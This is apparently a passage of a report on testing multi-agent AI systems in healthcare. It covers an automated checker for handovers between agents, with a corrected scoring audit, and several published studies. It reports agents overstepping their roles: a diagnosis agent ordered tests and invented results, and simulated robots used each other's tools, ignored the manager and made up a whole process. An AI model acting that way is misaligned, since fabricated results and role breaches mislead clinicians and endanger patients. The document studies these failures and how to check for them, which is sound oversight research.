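Maat, a program that makes comparisons of this kind, checks each handover between agents against an "anchor", a stored set of facts and rules that the work must respect. The check uses no language model, so the same handover always gets the same result under the same rules and settings. In one demonstration, a pricing agent applied a 40 percent discount although the contract allowed only 10 percent, and Maat stopped the handover before the next agent could issue the invoice.

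Elina, who works for the company behind Maat, tested it in 522 trials of six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. The trials included planted faults, such as a changed customer identity or an inflated insurance payment. Each run's score came from a fixed list of seven checks, and a run that Maat stopped because of a real fault received full marks.

The first version of the paper reported better scores in all six workflows. An audit then found that the scoring for three of them had given full marks to any early stop, whether or not there was a fault. Elina reviewed all 94 stops by hand and found that 45 had caught a planted fault, 13 had caught a real fault nobody had planted, and one was a justified request for help. The other 35, or 37 percent, were false alarms.

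The table gives the change in score compared with the same workflow without Maat. The fourth column includes only runs that finished or that Maat stopped because of a verified fault. The last column counts every other stop as failed work.

| Workflow | Stops | False alarms | Change without unjustified stops | Change with them counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
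| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Business process review | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |

The fourth column overstates Maat's performance because it leaves out the runs where Maat did the most damage. For hospital triage, it keeps only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. In six of those nine, Maat had stopped the work and so automatically received full marks. The last column is closer to what a hospital would experience, since a false alarm leaves a patient waiting until somebody restarts the work.

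Most of the false alarms came from ordinary faults in Maat's settings and checks. In 22 cases, settings left over from earlier trials made the checks stricter, so Maat required details of where information had come from. The agents had supplied these details, but in a place Maat didn't check. In eight cases, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as missing. Elina reports that these faults have been fixed and that the fixes worked when replayed on the saved outputs, but there are no results from new runs yet.

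The tests provide very little evidence about role boundaries. One of Maat's seven groups of checks covers whether agents keep to their roles, but Elina acknowledges that the public evidence for it "remains limited". The six workflows mainly tested whether handovers were complete, details such as a patient's identity stayed the same, and the work followed business rules. Part of the software is proprietary, so outside researchers can't fully reproduce the results.

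Fixed rules can also miss a breach in free text, such as when the Results agent writes that there is "nothing to worry about in this culture". Removing the notes field from this handover would prevent such notes.

Software can use rules like these to check much of the hospital's record, including whether the receiver's role includes the task, whether the deciding physician is on duty and whether the authority lasts beyond the deadline. Maat also offers a mode that logs problems without stopping the work. The hospital should first run its rules in such a mode and have staff review what they would have blocked.

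A rule that never flags anything may be checking the wrong field, or the problem it checks for may never have occurred. Staff can find out which by submitting records with one deliberate mistake each, such as a culture offered to the Scheduling agent or an authority that expires on Tuesday. They should also submit correct records with unusual entries, such as one stating that the patient has no other pending tests. That record should pass, but one with the field left blank should fail.

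## What tests of healthcare agent teams have shown

The invented hospital's roles, access rules and handover protocol are only a design. Researchers have tested other teams of healthcare agents on old patient records, exam questions and simulated emergencies. Most of these tests measured whether the final answer was correct, and only a few counted how often an agent acted outside its role.

### Microsoft's orchestrator for tumour boards

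At a molecular tumour board, cancer specialists meet to agree on a patient's treatment. Someone first has to condense the patient's notes, scans and laboratory reports into a short summary. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, present Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, a team of agents that prepares for these meetings.

The system has separate agents for areas such as patient history, radiology, pathology, cancer staging and clinical guidelines. The orchestrator picks the agents a case needs, decides whose turn it is and manages their shared memory. It also runs verification checkpoints and records intermediate results, so staff can trace how the agents reached a conclusion. Clinicians use the system in Microsoft Teams, where they can write to the orchestrator or directly to one agent.

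Blondeel and colleagues tested only the patient-history agent. They used the de-identified records of 71 cancer patients and compared the agent's summaries with the ones clinicians had given at the meetings. Their main measure was recall, the share of facts in the clinicians' summaries that also appeared in the agent's.

| Prompt | Recall of all facts | Recall of important facts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.56 | 0.66 |
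| Specialised | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The specialised prompt instructed the agent to put events in date order and to prioritise details that matter to a tumour board, such as genetic markers and the response to each treatment. Even with this prompt, about one in six important facts was missing or incomplete in the agent's summary. Any agent that relied on the summary would be working from the same incomplete information.

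A language model split the summaries into separate facts, compared the facts and rated their importance. Its comparisons matched human judgement 88 percent of the time, but its importance ratings exactly matched human ratings only 60 percent of the time, so the figures for important facts are less certain.

The improvement is good evidence that a better prompt helps one agent write a fuller summary. The patient-history agent worked alone, so the result is not evidence about role boundaries or handovers. Blondeel and colleagues leave the tracing of omissions and distortions between agents to future work.

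### Up to 80 tasks at once

In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York compared a whole team of agents with a single agent. They gave each batches of 5 to 80 tasks, which were finding research abstracts, extracting details from discharge notes and calculating doses. The single agent received the whole batch at once and could use every tool. In the team, an orchestrator sent each task to a worker agent that had only one tool.

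| Tasks in the batch | Team's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 73.1% |
| 80 | 65.3% | 16.6% |

These figures combine four language models. With the best of them, GPT-4.1-mini, the team stayed above 91 percent at every batch size, while the single agent fell from 96 to 33.9 percent.

The team also used far fewer tokens for large batches. With GPT-4.1-mini and 80 tasks, it used about 60,000 tokens, while the single agent used 3.9 million, or 65 times as many. For small batches, the extra calls to an orchestrator can make a team use more tokens than a single agent with some models. With five tasks, the GPT-4.1-mini team took about three times as long as the single agent, but with 80 it took just over a third as long. The paper gives these times in seconds, which would mean four days for the single agent's largest batch, so the unit may be wrong.

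The results from Klang and colleagues are strong evidence against giving one agent a long list of unrelated tasks in a single conversation, but weaker evidence for specialist roles. The same agent, with all the tools and no assigned role, might do just as well if a simple program started it afresh for each task, but the researchers didn't test that arrangement. The comparison is also less clear because, with the two weakest models, many of the single agent's large batches failed early and returned no valid output.

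The team's accuracy fell by 25 points, although each worker still handled one task at a time. The orchestrator had to manage the whole list, so it may have caused some of the errors by sending tasks to the wrong worker or combining the answers incorrectly. The team got a third of these tasks wrong, so it is not ready to calculate doses.

The discharge notes came from de-identified patient records, and the team generated the dosing problems from templates. The researchers didn't measure role violations, and a worker with one tool had few ways to commit them. According to Mount Sinai's press release, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, the team next plans to test such systems in clinical settings with real-time patient data.

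### When the best parts make a poor team

A hospital that buys agents separately might choose the best product for each job. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 2,400 real, de-identified cases from one hospital. The patients had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain, and each had one of four conditions, including appendicitis.

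One agent requested examinations and tests, a second classified the laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses. The researchers used half the cases to find the best model for each step and combined those models into a "Best of Breed" team. They then compared this team with 25 other teams and 8 single agents on 1,190 of the remaining cases.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Diagnosis agent tried to order tests | System invented test results |
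|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Breed team | 67.7% | 165 cases (13.9%) | 165 cases (13.9%) |
| Most accurate team | 77.4% | 9 cases (0.8%) | 5 cases (0.4%) |
| Most accurate single agent | 75.6% | Part of its job | Not reported |

Ordering tests was outside the diagnosis agent's role, so the third column counts role-boundary failures. Few other studies have counted these failures on real patient records. The orchestrator moved each case through the steps in a fixed order, so the diagnosis agent couldn't send a case back for more tests. In the Best of Breed team, the diagnosis agent requested tests anyway, and it made up results at the same rate, presumably in the same cases.

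The diagnosis agent had to make a diagnosis but had neither the information it needed nor a way to get it. The same could happen to the hypothetical Medication agent if the admission list were missing and it couldn't ask the Records agent for it. A rule against making up a list would be useful, but the agent would still need someone to ask for the real one.

Bedi and colleagues' results suggest that much of the Best of Breed team's lower accuracy came from how they chose its test-ordering agent. They scored each candidate by dividing its coverage of the recommended kinds of test by the number of tests it ordered, which rewards ordering few tests. The winner, GPT-4o, covered only 46 percent of the recommended kinds when it worked in the Best of Breed team, compared with 71 percent for the test-ordering agent in the most accurate team. This is a simpler explanation than that of Bedi and colleagues,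 who think that models from different companies communicate differently and lose information when they work together.

All seven teams in which GPT-4o ordered the tests scored between 67 and 72 percent. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o in that role and the other two agents stayed the same, accuracy rose to 73.2 percent. With a Llama model in that role, it rose to 72.8 percent. Either replacement closed more than half the gap to the best team, even though both teams also mixed models from three companies. Poor communication between models may explain some of the remaining gap.

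Across all the systems, dividing the work made little difference to diagnosis. If each team is compared with each single agent, the team diagnoses more accurately in 52.9 percent of pairs. Teams did better at the separate steps, scoring higher on interpreting laboratory values in 87.5 percent of pairs. A hospital that tested only the steps would therefore have overestimated the benefit to patients.

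### What goes wrong when medical agents confer

Some medical systems give several agents the same case and have them discuss it. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (*MedAgentAudit*, 2025) ran six such systems on 3,600 questions. The questions came from medical exams, research abstracts and collections of medical images, so the tests involved no live care and mostly no patient records. Two annotators labelled what went wrong, and their agreement on 200 runs was high (kappa = 0.82).

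| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The agents share a gap in their model's abilities and agree on a wrong answer | 19.7% |
| An agent misreads a medical image | 16.5% |
| An agent applies incorrect medical knowledge | 13.5% |
| The outcome depends only on the agents' first answers | 10.1% |
| Agents with specialist roles give generic answers | 8.4% |
| A majority overrules a correct minority | 5.9% |
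| The system neglects a high-risk possibility | 4.3% |
| The system counts votes and ignores the quality of the evidence | 3.0% |
| Important correct information gets lost | 1.7% |

None of these labels covers cases where an agent oversteps its role. A "cardiologist" agent that gives the same answer as any other agent hasn't broken a rule, but its role has added nothing. Discussion often added nothing either, since in 68.6 percent of the successful runs every agent had the right answer before the discussion began.

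A separate measurement suggests that information loss is more common than the 1.7 percent figure implies. Gu and colleagues used another language model to pick out the facts needed for a correct answer and check whether they were still present at the conclusion. The six systems' average losses ranged from 11 to 63 percent of these facts. Losing many of them probably didn't change the answer to an exam question. But when a hospital discharges a patient, a fact that doesn't affect today's decision, such as an old allergy, may matter to the family doctor next month.

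The share of important disagreements that the agents left unaddressed fell from 66 percent after one round of discussion to 31 percent after three. But the systems also relied more on votes as discussion went on. A wrong majority won over a correct minority in 24 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the system, and a correct minority won over a wrong majority in no more than 2.3 percent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple condition for when discussion makes agents less accurate. Suppose that a share p of the agents' answers are correct. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The change in accuracy is:

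change = (1 − p) × a − p × b

Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in a round, and b the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. Accuracy falls whenever p is greater than a / (a + b). For example, if a is 0.10 and b is 0.05, the threshold is about 0.67. Agents that start at 80 percent accuracy would lose two percentage points in the first round, because although a wrong agent is twice as likely to switch as a right one, there are four times as many right agents. The formula assumes that a and b do not depend on how many other agents are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion.

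For the invented hospital, these results are another reason to let the physician see any disagreement between the Records and Medication agents.

### Robot teams in a simulated emergency room

Bai, Ding and Taylor (2025) argue in *From Virtual Agents to Robot Teams* that roles are stricter for hospital robots than for software agents. An agent that writes reports can sometimes do a search agent's work without causing harm, but a robot built to display information can't guide a doctor to a patient's room. A failed step also stops the steps that depend on it, since treatment can't begin until the doctor arrives.

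*From MAS to MARS* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, measured how well a team of simulated robots kept to such roles. A manager robot led three others, which guided staff to rooms, collected their details and displayed the make-up of the care team. Each of the three had its own tool, and the manager was supposed only to delegate and deal with problems. The tools returned scripted answers. In the first task, the staff member the patient needed was unavailable, so the manager had to find an alternative or escalate.

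The researchers ran the team five times with basic instructions and five times with a detailed reference document, and scored each kind of behaviour from 0 to 1. The document listed each robot's responsibilities and tools, explained how to recognise success and failure, and gave steps for recovering from problems.

| Behaviour | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Manager delegates to the right robot | 0.33 | 0.73 |
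| Robot uses the right tool | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Robot reports its result to the manager | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Manager judges correctly whether a task is complete | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Manager deals with a reported problem | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overall success | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The written knowledge clearly helped, even in so few runs, but the manager still didn't deal with any problem in time when it was provided. Robots used each other's tools at least once in each of the ten runs. In eight runs, including at least three of the five with the written knowledge, the manager did another robot's work or delegated its own.

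The document stated which tools each robot could use, but the software let the manager use the others' tools. A permission check would have blocked those tool calls.

Bai and colleagues then changed how the robots communicated. The software required the manager to respond after every task, and each robot had to interpret its tool's output and report back. Over 20 runs, overall success averaged 89 percent, and the score for dealing with problems reached 0.90. They credit most of the improvement to the new structure, but they had also moved the team to a different agent framework, which may account for some of it. In two of the 20 runs, the manager delegated nothing and made up the entire process.

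The researchers did another 20 runs with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, in place of GPT-4o. With o3, the robots escalated to a person in 13 runs, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. But they also departed from their instructions in 14 runs, compared with 4, and ignored requests from the manager in 9, which never happened with GPT-4o. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these counts are a poor guide to current systems.

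None of the main studies so far involved live care, and only two counted role violations.

| Study | What the agents worked on | Did the researchers measure role violations? |
|---|---|---|
| Blondeel and colleagues | Real records | No, only one agent took part |
| Klang and colleagues | Real discharge notes, research abstracts and generated dosing problems | No |
| Bedi and colleagues | Real records | Yes, when a diagnosis agent ordered tests |
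| Gu and colleagues | Exam questions, research abstracts and medical images | No, only whether a role produced specialist answers |
| Bai and colleagues | A simulation | Yes, including use of other robots' tools |

Ruan and colleagues also counted broken duties among simulated hospital staff, but again without real patients.

### One agent or several

Researchers disagree about whether to divide roles among agents. Supporters argue that a team handles heavy workloads better than a single agent, leaves a clearer record and lets a hospital restrict what each agent can access. Critics argue that information gets lost between agents and that a team's advantage tends to disappear in fair comparisons with a single agent.

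*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the critics' case most directly. It compared a single model, which answered each question five times and took a majority vote, with six systems that design agent teams automatically. The tests covered science questions, advanced mathematics, programming and web research, but no medical tasks. The single model usually did at least as well, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did better.

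Specialist roles in these teams often had little effect. In one system, agents built on GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90 percent of cases. Replacing the system's experts with identical "assistants" raised accuracy from 53.4 to 54.4 percent.

But the same study includes a strong result for a team that people designed. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote financial problems that divide naturally into parts, with long price tables and several investors whose trades an agent can analyse separately. One agent extracted the relevant prices and another did the calculations for each investor. With GPT-5, the team solved 96.5 percent of the problems, compared with 57.0 percent for the single model, at a similar cost. With GPT-4o, the team did no better than the single model.

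Ordinary code also coordinated that team and made the final comparison between investors, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Neither experiment measured role violations. The results are therefore evidence against adding agents by default, but they don't show that a carefully designed team is a bad idea.

Other comparisons suggest that many reported gains come from extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that had also answered several times or had a similar computing budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer, the team lost its advantage when the single model's answer was chosen by a vote over several attempts. In a data set from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was correct 67.0 percent of the time, a five-agent debate 71.5 percent,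 and a simple vote over the agents' first answers 74.7 percent.

A team can look much better than it is when it is compared with a single model that gets only one attempt. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that teams of small models reached 89 percent accuracy on a navigation puzzle, while a stronger model working alone reached 10 percent. The stronger model had only one attempt, so the teams' extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

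Majority voting works for questions with short answers, but it can't combine five different discharge summaries. For summaries, a fairer comparison for an agent team would be a single model that writes five versions, then reads them all and produces a final one.

*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) points out that the usual test questions don't require agents to coordinate, so they can't reliably show whether a team's structure helps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses a related idea mathematically. Messages between agents can't add information about the correct answer if:

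I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

Y is the correct answer, X_shared is what every agent knows, and X₁ to X_K are what each of the K agents knows separately. The formula means that the agents' separate knowledge adds no information about the answer beyond what they all know. This is true of most exam questions, where every agent reads the same text. Discussion may still help by giving the models more time to work, but letting one model work for longer would do the same.

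The invented hospital differs from an exam because its access rules deliberately give each agent different information. Communication can help in that case, but it isn't guaranteed to. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between debating agents, the agents scored worse than random guessing among four options.

Medical results are similarly mixed. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* compared an orchestrated team with single models at spotting warning signs in written cases. The team improved reliably only when its prompts also included clinical guidelines. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a test in which clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and improved accuracy by 0.5 to 8.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Another review, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology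 workflow*, reports more favourable results. Single models invented findings in 8 to 15 percent of outputs, and cross-checking by several agents, together with a search of reference material, brought this close to zero. The search may account for much of that improvement, and the experiments used artificial or specially selected cases. In these comparisons, all three sources focus on accuracy and cost, not on whether agents overstepped their roles.

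The workload argument has the best support, from Klang and colleagues, but their results mainly favour separate conversations. The argument about clearer records is mostly untested. Mahmud Omar, a co-author of the study, says in Mount Sinai's press release that nobody can trace where a single agent went wrong, whereas an orchestrator logs every step. But software can log a single agent's tool calls too. Separate agents may well make the log easier to read, but testing this would require reviewers to look for errors in both kinds of log.

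The accuracy comparisons don't address restricted access, because their single agents could see everything the task required. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that when a team's agents all used the same model, a single agent using that model could do all of the team's work on a travel-planning test just as successfully and for less money. In a hospital, however, that single agent would both read the chart and write to the patient, so it could disclose anything in the chart by mistake. Separate agents reduce this risk if software enforces the separation, which it failed to do for the robots.

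The hospital could therefore use access and authority to decide which roles to separate, and merge the rest. The Records and Medication agents are candidates for merging because both handle the patient's medicines and a single agent would remove a handover, but the agent that checks for interactions could then read ordinary chart notes. The Patient-message agent should stay separate because it writes to someone outside the hospital. To test the smaller team fairly, staff could run both versions on the same past discharges, with the same models and budget, and count lost facts and role violations as well as correct medicine lists.
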